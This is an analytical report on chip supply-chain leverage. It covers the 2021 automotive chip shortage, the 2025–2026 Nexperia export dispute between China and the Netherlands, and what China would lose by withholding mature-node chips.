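*Chipmakers to carmakers* (Hetzner, 2021) reports that in September 2021 Murat Aksel, Volkswagen's head of procurement, complained that the company could not build a $50,000 car because it lacked a 50-cent chip. If each of the 9.5 million vehicles lost in 2021 had lacked one such chip, the missing chips would have cost $4.75 million. Many cars lacked several chips, and some cost much more, but the value of the missing parts was still tiny compared with the lost sales.

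When a missing chip stops a carmaker from building a car, the company loses less than the price of the car, because it doesn't spend money on the materials and other parts. If those would have cost $35,000 for a $50,000 car, the company loses $15,000, or 30,000 times the price of a 50-cent chip. It loses less if it can park the unfinished car and complete it later.

A carmaker could offer 100 times the normal price for the chip and add only about $50 to the cost of the car. But higher offers did little to end the shortage, partly because a new batch of chips takes months to make. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a work of economic theory, gives another reason. Formal and informal contracts keep prices from adjusting, so scarce parts do not necessarily go to the buyers who would lose most without them. McKinsey thought that extra payments could speed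 up production if rushed orders made up less than 5% of a factory's output.

### Thin stocks and the chips in short supply

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, drew on more than 150 responses from chipmakers and their customers. It reported that buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. Their stocks of other chips may have been larger. With three to five days of stock, an American factory might have to stop work if a chip plant overseas closed for two or three weeks.

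The shortages were worst in three groups of chips, and the department gave examples of the nodes affected:

| Type of chip | Nodes in short supply |
|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 nm |
| Analog chips | 40, 130, 160, 180 and 800 nm |
| Optoelectronic chips, which detect or emit light | 65, 110 and 180 nm |

All of these nodes are mature. Respondents named wafer fabrication capacity as the main bottleneck, but also reported shortages of materials and of packaging and testing capacity. Chip factories had been running at more than 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, so existing plants could add little output.

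### Why replacements took so long

Car chips must meet much stricter requirements than phone chips. According to US International Trade Commission figures that the Alliance cites, a car chip must work at temperatures from −40 to 300 degrees Fahrenheit (−40 to about 150 degrees Celsius) and last 15 years, and carmakers may need to keep buying it for up to 30 years. Makers of consumer electronics tolerate failure rates approaching 1,000 per million chips, while carmakers aim for zero per billion. At a failure rate of 1,000 per million, an average car, which has more than 1,700 chips, would contain about 1.7 faulty ones.

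Buyers therefore have to qualify each replacement, which means testing it before they can use it. Design News lists several of the standards involved, including AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests for car chips, and ISO 26262, which covers the safety of a car's electronics. If the new chip's connections differ from the old one's, engineers also have to redesign the circuit board and may have to recertify it. A Qualcomm executive told Hetzner that such a change could even affect the car's chassis.

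The time required depends on how much has to change:

| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Make more of a chip already in production | Can exceed 4 months | McKinsey |
| Move production to another site | About 6 months more | McKinsey |
| Adapt a chip to another manufacturing process and validate it | 6 to 12 months, longer for car chips | Design News |
| Switch to another manufacturer | A year or more in addition to production time | McKinsey |
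| Build a chip factory | 2 years or longer | Congressional Research Service |

By these figures, getting a chip from another site takes about 10 months, or 300 days, and getting one from another manufacturer takes at least 16 months. In the earlier hypothetical, a Chinese threat could work if buyers needed between 167 and 300 days to switch. Moving to another site would take about as long as the upper limit of that range. Changing manufacturer would take so long that China's own losses would exceed what it stood to gain. But a buyer can switch much sooner if another company already sells an equivalent part, because nobody has to redesign the chip.

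New factories came too late to help during most of the shortage. In May 2021, Infineon's operations chief expected the capacity that foundries were building to arrive only in 2023 (Fortune, 2021). Chipmakers had committed $382 billion to expansion by the end of 2021, but IHS Markit estimated that only 6% of it, about $23 billion, would help supply the older chips that cars need (Congressional Research Service, *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production*, 2021).

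Low margins and competition from old, paid-off production lines discouraged investment in these chips. Many of them are made on 8-inch wafers, and equipment for those wafers was no longer readily available. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told Hetzner that building new factories for old processes made "no economic or strategic sense" and that carmakers should move their designs to newer ones. S&P Global Mobility points out that analog and power chips would gain little from such a move.

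Carmakers also had less influence over foundries than their size might suggest. TSMC made an estimated 70% of the processors in cars' electronic control units but got only 3% of its revenue from the car industry. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, recalled an urgent request from a carmaker for 25 wafers, when he was used to orders of 25,000.

Foundries had reason to distrust the orders they did receive. Buyers who feared shortages were ordering more chips than they needed, sometimes from several suppliers. McKinsey's *Semiconductor shortage* projected that orders in 2022 would cover enough chips for about 120 million cars, compared with forecast sales of 83 million. Foundries that built enough capacity to fill all those orders would have had far too much once buyers stopped ordering extra.

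In the meantime, carmakers found ways to use fewer of the missing chips. MIT Sloan reports that they left out features such as USB ports and rewrote software so that one chip could do more work. Some bought chips with more memory than they needed or put consumer-grade parts through extra tests.

The shortage eased as demand for phones and computers weakened and some chipmakers shifted capacity to car chips. Deliveries also became more predictable, which let carmakers plan around the chips they could get. S&P Global Mobility found in July 2023 that the industry had adapted but the underlying lack of mature-node capacity remained. The end of the shortage is therefore weak evidence that carmakers can quickly find new suppliers.

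### How far the case applies to a Chinese cutoff

The car chip shortage shows how much missing chips can cost and how long a shortage can last. It is not evidence that China could cause one, because no government withheld chips from carmakers in 2020–2023.

A Chinese cutoff could cause a shorter or less severe shortage than the pandemic did. During the pandemic, virtually all suppliers ran short at the same time, so buyers had few alternatives. If only Chinese plants stopped supplying them, the factories that make the other two-thirds of the world's mature-node chips would still be running. Those factories could replace fewer of the missing chips if they were already full, as many were in 2026.

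In a deliberate cutoff, Beijing could also keep supplying Chinese carmakers and concentrate the shortage abroad. The 2020–2023 shortage reduced production in China as well as elsewhere. By November 2021, China had lost production of 1.8 million vehicles, about 7% of its usual annual output, and North America had lost more than 3 million, or about 18%.

### What carmakers changed

Carmakers had traditionally left chip purchases to their parts suppliers, but during the shortage several began dealing with chipmakers directly. General Motors agreed in October 2021 to buy chips for electric cars from Wolfspeed, and announced partnerships with seven chip producers the following month. Ford began working with the American foundry GlobalFoundries. Toyota and its parts supplier Denso took minority stakes in a TSMC venture in Japan. The venture's factory began making chips for cars and image sensors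 in December 2024, three years after the venture was founded.

Contracts also became longer. The chipmaker Microchip had let customers cancel orders up to 90 days ahead, but it began to prioritize those that committed to 12 months of non-cancellable orders. McKinsey advised carmakers to hold more stock and pay to qualify second sources.

Larger stocks of a few critical parts need not cost much, but it is difficult to know in advance which cheap part will run out. A carmaker that builds 10,000 cars a day could hold 200 days' supply of a 50-cent chip for $1 million. The same supply of every chip in the car would cost $1 billion, based on S&P Global Mobility's estimate of $500 worth of chips per car in 2020.

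Carmakers rarely publish their chip stocks, so the evidence on whether these changes lasted is indirect. Many companies in the Commerce Department's 2024 survey, which was not limited to carmakers, still could not tell whether they used Chinese-made chips. Nissan and Honda had to cut production again when Nexperia's parts ran short in 2025, which suggests that stocks and second sources did not fully cover even cheap, standard parts. Neither of the best-known agreements of 2021 secured a supply of ordinary diodes. Wolfspeed was to supply General Motors with chips for electric cars, and Ford and GlobalFoundries planned to develop future chips together.

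## What happened when supply was cut: the Nexperia dispute

In October 2025 the Chinese government barred the chipmaker Nexperia from exporting parts from its Chinese plants without a licence. Within 23 days Honda was cutting car production in North America. The dispute is better evidence than the pandemic chip shortage of what a deliberate Chinese cutoff would do, because no government imposed that shortage. But Beijing was responding to Dutch intervention in a Chinese-owned company, and most of the chips it held back were made from wafers produced in Europe.

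### What Nexperia makes and where

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips. It was part of the Dutch electronics group Philips and later of NXP, which sold it to Chinese investors in 2017. The Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019, according to a timeline that Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economic affairs minister, sent to parliament (*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

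Nexperia ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Yole Group's *Under the hood* puts Nexperia's 2024 revenue at $2.06 billion, over half of it from cars, so the average part sold for less than two cents. Nearly every circuit board in a car needs such parts. S&P Global's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* reports on teardowns of about 100 vehicles, each of which contained dozens to hundreds of Nexperia chips.

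Nexperia fabricates most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sends them to Asia for packaging and testing. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from one packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to the head of Nexperia's Chinese business in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Plants in Wuxi, Malaysia and the Philippines packaged the rest. A diode made in Hamburg for a German car could therefore be packaged in Dongguan and shipped back to Germany.

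### From security talks to the Dutch order

European governments had been uneasy about Nexperia's ownership for years. Britain forced the company to sell a chip factory in Newport, and Germany excluded it from subsidies. In late 2023 Nexperia approached the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs to discuss security concerns. Its Dutch and European managers drew up plans for an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, rejected the plans as "unacceptable".

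The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia could lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed, and said it was "almost certain" that he would have to go. On 29 September the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

From 18 September the ministry also received reports that Zhang was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled, and that he had advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites. According to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, he had also pressed Nexperia to order $200 million of wafers from WingSkySemi, a company he had founded, when Nexperia needed only $70 million to $80 million worth. Dutch judges later said this "bordered on recklessness".

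On 30 September Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block, for up to a year, decisions that could harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or survival. He told parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that normal production could continue. The order applied to all 30 of the group's entities worldwide, including those in China, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech loses control of Dutch chipmaker Nexperia after government freeze* (2025).

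The next day several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes over how companies are run, to investigate Zhang's management. The court suspended him on 1 October, according to Caixin Global, or 2 October, according to Karremans. After a hearing, it confirmed the suspension on 7 October, appointed an independent director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. These measures took control of Nexperia away from Wingtech, which remained its owner.

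### The export ban and the wafer halt

On 4 October Chinese officials told the Dutch government that an export control aimed only at Nexperia would take effect that day. Karremans explains in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, that the control was formally a licence requirement for every Nexperia product leaving China. Most news reports called it a ban. Licences were slow and uncertain, so exports from Dongguan stopped.

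Nexperia's Chinese managers then broke with the head office in Nijmegen. According to Nexperia, they refused to pay for wafers, opened their own bank accounts and took the corporate seals, the stamps that make a company's documents binding in China. By 23 October the Chinese business was selling to local distributors again, but only for the Chinese market and only in yuan.

The Dutch side then cut supplies in the other direction. In a letter dated 29 October, interim chief executive Stefan Tilger wrote that Nexperia had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October because of the unpaid bills. Nexperia later said it had not stopped all wafer shipments, since it was selling wafers directly to customers, who could have them packaged elsewhere. It estimated that Dongguan had enough wafers and finished products for several months. The Chinese business said its wafers would last until the end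 of the year.

Beijing started to relax its restrictions after talks with Washington. On 1 November the White House announced, as part of a wider trade truce, that China would let Nexperia's exports resume. The German parts maker Aumovio reported the first exemption on 6 November, and Beijing confirmed four days later that it had granted some. On 19 November, 46 days after the export control took effect, Karremans suspended his order, calling China's measures "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

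The exemptions did not restore normal supply. On 28 November Nexperia warned that some customers were about to halt production because its Chinese units still refused to cooperate. Zhang's suspension and the court's control of the shares remained in force.

### Which carmakers lost production

Honda gave the most detailed figures. It told its American dealers that the shortage would affect about 110,000 Honda and Acura vehicles built in North America, according to CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025). SemiMedia reports that Honda expected chip shortages to reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or nearly $1 billion, in the year to March 2026. That reduction is almost half of Nexperia's annual revenue.

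The loss is about $8,900 per vehicle. If all of it fell in the four weeks between 27 October and 24 November, when Honda hoped to return to normal production, the company lost about $35 million a day. That is about 12% of the $300 million a day in the hypothetical cutoff that illustrates the test of leverage, and it comes from one carmaker's shortage of very cheap parts.

Honda also cut its forecast of worldwide car sales by 280,000, but that figure overstates the effect of the shortage. Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes the cut partly to weak demand in Asia.

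Honda's stoppages came in two waves:

| Location | What Honda did or planned | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| North American plants | Adjusted production | From 27 October 2025 |
| Celaya, Mexico | Stopped production | From 28 October 2025 |
| Three factories in China | Stop production | 29 December 2025 to 2 January 2026 |
| Several sites in Japan | Stop for two days, then run at a reduced rate | 5 to 9 January 2026 |

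The Celaya plant can build about 200,000 vehicles a year, so four idle weeks would have reduced output by about 15,000. Most of the 110,000-vehicle loss must therefore have come from Honda's other North American plants.

3DTested's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan* describes the second wave of stoppages, which began seven weeks after Beijing confirmed the first exemptions. The export control cannot have directly caused the stoppages in China, because Nexperia's Dongguan plant did not need an export licence to supply factories there. The wafer halt and the split within Nexperia are more likely causes.

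Losses at other carmakers are harder to establish, and there appears to be no published total for the industry. Nissan also cut production, and DIGITIMES reported in November that the shortage had affected 900 cars in one week at a carmaker other than Honda. Karremans told parliament that some companies' production lines had stopped, but did not name the companies. Even if the industry lost ten times as many vehicles as Honda, its loss of 1.1 million would be about an eighth of the number lost to the chip shortage in 2021.

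### How buyers coped

Carmakers had little time to react. An American parts makers' association warned that US car plants were two to four weeks from "significant impacts", according to IET's *Chip shortages could threaten US and European car production amid China tensions*. In early November the European carmakers' association said some of its members had enough chips for only a few days.

Volkswagen reported at the end of October that its chip stocks would last about another week. By 6 November it had found alternative suppliers. Hazarika points out that buyers who switched still had to requalify the control units containing the new parts and test them for safety.

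Other buyers applied to Beijing for exemptions or bought wafers directly from Nexperia. Some could get finished parts from Dongguan, but in November Nexperia's head office warned that products packaged in China after 13 October might not be authentic or meet its quality standards, so these buyers had to accept that risk or go short of parts.

Nexperia itself took much longer to replace the packaging it had lost. It began adding capacity at its other plants, which it expected to do in stages during 2026. In July 2026 the company said it was giving customers more capacity "week by week" after months of tight supply, according to *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026). That was more than nine months after the cutoff, close to the ten months that McKinsey's figures imply for getting a chip from another site. Meanwhile, carmakers avoided a longer stoppage by using stocks, exempted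 shipments and other companies' parts.

There is little evidence on how the dispute affected prices. Demand from AI data centres pushed up chip prices in 2026, so any effect is hard to isolate. Nexperia's Chinese business lowered the prices of some new products that August.

### Two companies with one name

Each half of Nexperia has spent 2026 replacing the manufacturing stage that the other half controls. The Chinese business, which could no longer get wafers from Europe, told customers in December 2025 that it had secured enough Chinese wafers for 2026. It worked with Chinese manufacturers to move production to 12-inch wafers, which yield more chips per wafer because they have 2.25 times the area of 8-inch wafers. In March 2026 it announced that it had made small batches of transistors and similar parts on 12-inch wafers.

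In August the business launched a range of these products in Shanghai. Its top executive said it had reached mass production less than 11 months after losing its wafer supply, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang Jie, 2026) in the state newspaper *China Daily*. Yicai Global more cautiously describes the output in July and August as "risk production", the trial runs before a process is fully approved. The head of the Chinese business expected its three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026.

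The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers. Li (2026), in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, sees a prospect of increasingly separate Chinese and European supply chains. If both halves finish rebuilding, Beijing will no longer be able to stop most of the Dutch company's output by closing Dongguan, and the Dutch company will no longer be able to leave Dongguan without wafers. Customers have already moved some business elsewhere. People in the industry told Yicai Global that other power chip makers had probably taken some of the Chinese unit's market share.

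### The legal fight in 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management. According to *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), the court found valid reasons to doubt that Zhang had run the company properly, and it kept both his suspension and the administrator in place. If the court finds mismanagement based on the investigators' report, it can make permanent changes, such as dismissing directors.

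Three large claims for compensation have grown out of the dispute:

| Claimant | Against | Amount | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingtech | The Dutch state | Up to $8 billion | International arbitration |
| Wingtech | Nexperia, its equipment business and three executives | 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) | Dongguan |
| Nexperia | Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese business | $2 billion | Amsterdam |

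Wingtech filed its Chinese lawsuit in May. In August the Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million), until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Nexperia (2026) said the freeze did not affect its daily operations. It had already lost control of its Chinese subsidiaries, but the freeze makes them harder to sell or restructure as part of a settlement.

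Nexperia's claim became public in early November. The company accuses Wingtech and the other defendants of breaching internal agreements and building a separate, competing supply chain in China. Wingtech denies the allegations, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court has also granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the European Union.

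Dutch and Chinese courts are now issuing conflicting orders. On 2 November Wingtech received a Dongguan ruling that barred the sale or transfer of shares in Nexperia and of certain intellectual property. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber forbade Wingtech to use that ruling to stop Nexperia from selling assets or seeking a long-term solution. It also gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. One of these sought all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company free of charge if the Dutch investigation continued.

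Most of these obligations carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's account in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A continuous violation would reach its limit in 20 days. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the Dutch ruling has no legal force in China. It also warns that anyone who helps breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

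The officials the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials earlier proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would control the rest. The officials accuse Wingtech of misrepresenting confidential talks, and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake and are not seeking to divide Nexperia. Any buyer would have to consider the risk of a lawsuit in China.

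### Conflicting explanations

Karremans has consistently said that he acted against Zhang's conduct and not against China. He argues that without the order, Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe. In *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (Karremans, 2025), he defends the division of work between European wafer factories and Asian packaging plants as a mutual dependence that makes supply more secure. He feared that the dependence would become one-sided, with Europe relying on China.

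In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament of 19 November, the minister overstated one part of his case by calling Nexperia the last company able to produce legacy chips in Europe. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics all make such chips there. A month later he made a narrower claim, referring to the last European capacity for Nexperia's type of chip.

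Karremans also says that the US government played no part in his decision. The American warning in June is a reason to question that claim, but it does not disprove it. CMS reports that the directors who petitioned the court had been considering legal action before he intervened, and the wafer order gave them separate grounds to sue.

Washington may have contributed less directly. The Enterprise Chamber found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy under the threat of sanctions. If he did, US restrictions encouraged the transfers that led to the Dutch order, which in turn led to the Chinese export control.

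The court says that it judged only what Nexperia's interests required and that the minister's order played no role in its February decision. Wingtech told the Dutch Supreme Court that the original proceedings were unfair because the judges had acted in a single day without hearing its side and the Dutch state's involvement had tainted the case, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. The minister's order and the court's intervention were legally separate, but Karremans confirms that the state supported the directors' requests in court, partly because suspending Zhang would help his order to work.

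Wingtech calls its loss of control an expropriation and blames discrimination against Chinese investors. The court replies that the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary and that the transfer of voting power is temporary. The transfer has now lasted 14 months. The Chinese commerce ministry holds the Dutch side responsible for the disruption to chip supplies and calls the court's "wrongful ruling" a key obstacle to a settlement.

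Judging by the order of events, Beijing's measure was the main cause of the first shortage outside China. It took effect three weeks before the wafer halt, and Dongguan still had stocks when the halt began. Responsibility for the later shortages is more evenly divided, because the Chinese managers had stopped following instructions and the Dutch managers had stopped sending them wafers.

### Packaging and corporate control as the source of China's hold

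Beijing could stop Nexperia's exports because the finished parts left from a plant in China. It could have done so even if Chinese foundries had made no chips, so China's mature-node wafer capacity had almost nothing to do with the cutoff. Beijing could also block exports from the packaging plants that American and European chipmakers own in China.

Karremans' order relied on the authority of the Dutch head office in Nijmegen over its subsidiaries, including the Chinese ones. The head office lost that authority over the Dongguan plant when local managers sided with Wingtech and began to run the plant themselves. Their control of the plant was separate from Beijing's export control, so the dispute continued after Beijing eased its restrictions. Managers at an American-owned plant in China would have less reason to break away from their head office, so Beijing might be able to stop the plant's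 exports without gaining a business that could operate independently.

Leverage from packaging may also be easier to escape than leverage from wafers. Nexperia already had plants in Malaysia and the Philippines that it could expand, and its supply was improving within ten months. A new wafer factory usually takes two years or longer to build, but the Chinese business replaced its European wafers in less than a year by using manufacturers that already had production lines. In both cases, recovery depended on suitable capacity already existing elsewhere.

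Mutual dependence did not protect either side as Karremans had hoped. Beijing blocked exports even though the Dongguan plant needed European wafers. The halt in wafer shipments did not restore the head office's control, and it gave the Chinese business a strong reason to find wafers in China, one of the outcomes the Dutch order was meant to prevent.

### What China won from the Dutch

The export control helped win a concession. Karremans wrote that suspending his order would contribute to the talks with China, and he linked the suspension to Beijing continuing to grant licences. According to Techzine, Bloomberg's sources had already described such an exchange in early November.

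The Dutch government gave up little protection when Karremans suspended his order. The court had already removed Zhang and taken control of the shares, and Karremans said these measures made him more confident about the suspension. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between sites. *W* was therefore low in the simple test of leverage.

Beijing has not achieved its larger demand, which was for Wingtech to regain control of Nexperia. The Dutch minister could suspend his own order but could not overrule a court. Courts would be less of an obstacle in a dispute over US AI chip controls, because most of those controls are regulations that an administration can relax without a judge's approval. But Washington probably values them far more than the Dutch government valued an order that would have expired within a year.

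### Whether China would start a cutoff

The case gives some reason to think Beijing would be willing to cut off supply again. It acted four days after the Dutch order and accepted harm to companies with no part in the dispute, including Honda. The licensing system also let it decide which customers received chips, so it could reward cooperation without fully lifting the control.

But Beijing had an unusually strong motive, because the Dutch government had intervened in a Chinese-owned company and a Dutch court had then taken control away from its owner. Beijing restricted only that company's products and began granting exemptions about a month later. It has since presented itself as a defender of stable chip supplies and blamed the Dutch for the disruption. A cutoff without such a provocation would be harder to justify to the European and Japanese governments whose companies would suffer.

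The Dutch order may not have been Beijing's only reason for the Chinese measure, which took effect five days after the US Affiliates Rule appeared. In November Karremans said his order had "partly" prompted the measure, but in December he called the measure a reaction to his order. If Beijing was also responding to the US rule, the measure was more closely tied to US export controls than the Dutch account suggests.

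Because China cut supply in reply to a seizure, the Nexperia dispute makes it more believable that China would retaliate against a severe new restriction, which could deter Washington from imposing one. The dispute is much weaker evidence that China would cut off chips to force the removal of controls that have existed since 2022. Beijing would then be the one disrupting an established situation, and it would have to keep up the pressure until Washington gave way.

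## What China would lose by withholding chips

Chinese chipmakers would lose little by giving up their direct sales abroad. Retaliation is the larger risk for China, because its factories still buy machines and chips from the countries that a broad cutoff would hit. How much China would lose therefore depends mostly on how many countries it targets at once.

### Lost sales

SMIC does little business abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 90.8% of its $3.19 billion revenue in China and 7.8% in the United States, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). The Chinese share was 80% in 2023 and, according to TrendForce (2025), 86.2% in the third quarter of 2025.

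SMIC's foreign sales therefore came to about $293 million in the quarter, or $3.2 million a day. A cutoff would cost SMIC less than that because it would save the cost of making the chips, though not the cost of machines it had already bought. Depreciation and amortisation made up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). If SMIC could avoid all its other production costs, losing every foreign customer would cost it about $175 million a quarter, or just under $2 million a day, compared with the $100 million a day that China lost in the hypothetical cutoff used to illustrate the test of leverage.

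SMIC could probably replace many of the lost orders. Its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the quarter, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company had shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster than overall demand. Chips for industry and cars made up 19.3% of its wafer revenue, up from 11.9% a year earlier.

Hua Hong and smaller chipmakers may depend more on exports, especially those that make diodes and transistors. The United States imported 15 billion chips from China in 2024 at about 14 cents each, for a total of roughly $2.1 billion. Part of that money went to foreign companies with plants in China. Losing these sales would hurt some firms badly but would hardly affect an industry as large as China's.

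China would lose much more if it also withheld finished goods that contain Chinese chips. The head of one European chipmaker said that half of the chips shipped to China later leave the country inside other products. If the same were true of the chips SMIC sells in China, about $1.4 billion worth would leave this way each quarter, five times SMIC's direct foreign sales. If the finished goods were worth 20 times as much as the SMIC chips in them, withholding them would cost China about $315 million a day in exports. Both ratios are assumptions, but they show why Beijing would want to keep exporting appliances and phones even while it withheld chips sold separately.

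### Machines, parts and servicing

China's chip factories still depend on foreign equipment. China spent $49.2 billion on imported chipmaking machines in 2024. That total included tools for advanced and memory chips, and some buyers were stocking up before controls tightened, but a country that could equip its own factories would not have needed to import on that scale. Chinese toolmakers have gained ground in cleaning, etching and deposition, but foreign lithography machines, which print the circuits, are harder to replace. ASML, which leads the lithography market, earned about 33% of its 2025 revenue in China, according to LatestLY.

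The Congressional Research Service found that most mature-node technology remained open to China in 2025, so other governments could still restrict much more. The US Entity List also has gaps because it covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names. The memory maker CXMT was not on the list and could buy American equipment. Washington accused some of the Chinese firms it added in September 2025 of supplying controlled tools to SMIC.

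A ban on new chipmaking machines would limit expansion but leave existing production lines running. A ban on parts and servicing would do more damage, because the machines need constant maintenance. Factories could use spare parts from stock at first, but output would fall as machines broke down. The simple test leaves out these losses, which could continue long after China resumed its chip exports.

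The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate) would impose both kinds of ban. It would prohibit exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also cut off foreign equipment, servicing and technical support to every factory run by SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT or the memory maker YMTC, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors.

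Existing controls focus mainly on individual factories, so a company can buy a machine for an old production line and later move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that the bill's supporters want company-wide controls to prevent this. Such controls would also cut off SMIC and Hua Hong's access to equipment for ordinary chips.

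The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls and American agencies the same deadline to publish their own regulations. If allies could not show progress by then, the Commerce Department would apply the controls to their companies directly through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron all use some American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* If the companies kept servicing those machines in breach of the rule, Washington could fine them or cut off their access to that technology.

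The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the measures needed to join the package, Faisal reports. If the bill became law at the end of December with the deadline unchanged, allies would have until late May 2027.

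The possibility of such a ban gives Beijing a reason not to provoke Washington with a chip cutoff. That reason would weaken once the ban took effect, because China would already have suffered the penalty. The ban might therefore make a cutoff more likely in the short term, but over several years it would reduce the output of the factories whose chips Beijing could withhold.

### Imported chips

China also buys many mature-node chips from other countries. Plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, met only about 23% of the country's demand for chips of all kinds in 2023. American, European and Japanese companies supply many of the chips in Chinese cars. If their governments responded to a Chinese embargo by withholding those chips, Chinese carmakers would lose production, as they did in the pandemic shortage.

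Beijing has nevertheless moved to restrict some of these imports. On 13 September 2025 its commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping case against American makers of analog chips. Such cases examine whether foreign companies sell goods at unfairly low prices, and they can lead to extra duties. This one covers interface chips and gate drivers made at 40 nanometres and above, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). Interface chips carry signals between parts of a machine, and gate drivers switch power transistors on and off.

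The complaint came from an industry association in Jiangsu province. According to 陳 (2025), its main evidence was that imports of these American chips rose by 37% between 2022 and 2024 while their prices fell by 52%, which means that China was buying more chips for about a third less money. But there was another explanation for the lower prices. Texas Instruments had cut its prices in 2023 to defend its share of the Chinese market, and the whole industry had too many chips after the pandemic, as Tom's Hardware's *China launches anti-dumping probe into U.S. analog chips* points out.

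The timing suggests that Beijing also wanted something to bargain with. It announced the case the day before trade talks with the United States began in Spain, according to Geopolitechs. In its statement on the case, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) complained that American export controls were suppressing China's chips and AI industry.

The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration expected a final ruling in the case on 13 September 2026, though China's commerce ministry could extend it by six months, to March 2027. The ministry appears not to have published a ruling, extension or withdrawal, and the case may have lapsed as part of the trade truce. The White House said on 1 November 2025 that China would drop its antitrust investigations of American chip companies, but Trivium China's *US says China will drop antitrust probes into US chip companies* (2025) questioned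 whether it was doing so.

Catarata (2025), in *China's semiconductor strategy*, reads the case as a sign of growing confidence in Chinese chips, and reports that four of the American companies likely to be affected, including Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, together held 41% of the Chinese market. Chinese buyers were still keen on American parts. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) reports that China's imports of American analog chips in July 2025 were the highest on record and more than four times as large as a year earlier, though still small overall. Some buyers may have been stocking up in case duties were imposed.

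Beijing's case against American analog chips covers fairly standard chips that Chinese companies already make and leaves out most of the analog market. *China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market* (Wei, 2025) estimates that duties could open up about $350 million of business to Chinese manufacturers. The case's narrow scope implies that Beijing is confident about these particular parts, but not that China could do without American analog chips in general. The Chinese industry's request for protection from cheap imports also implies that it is not yet sure of beating them.

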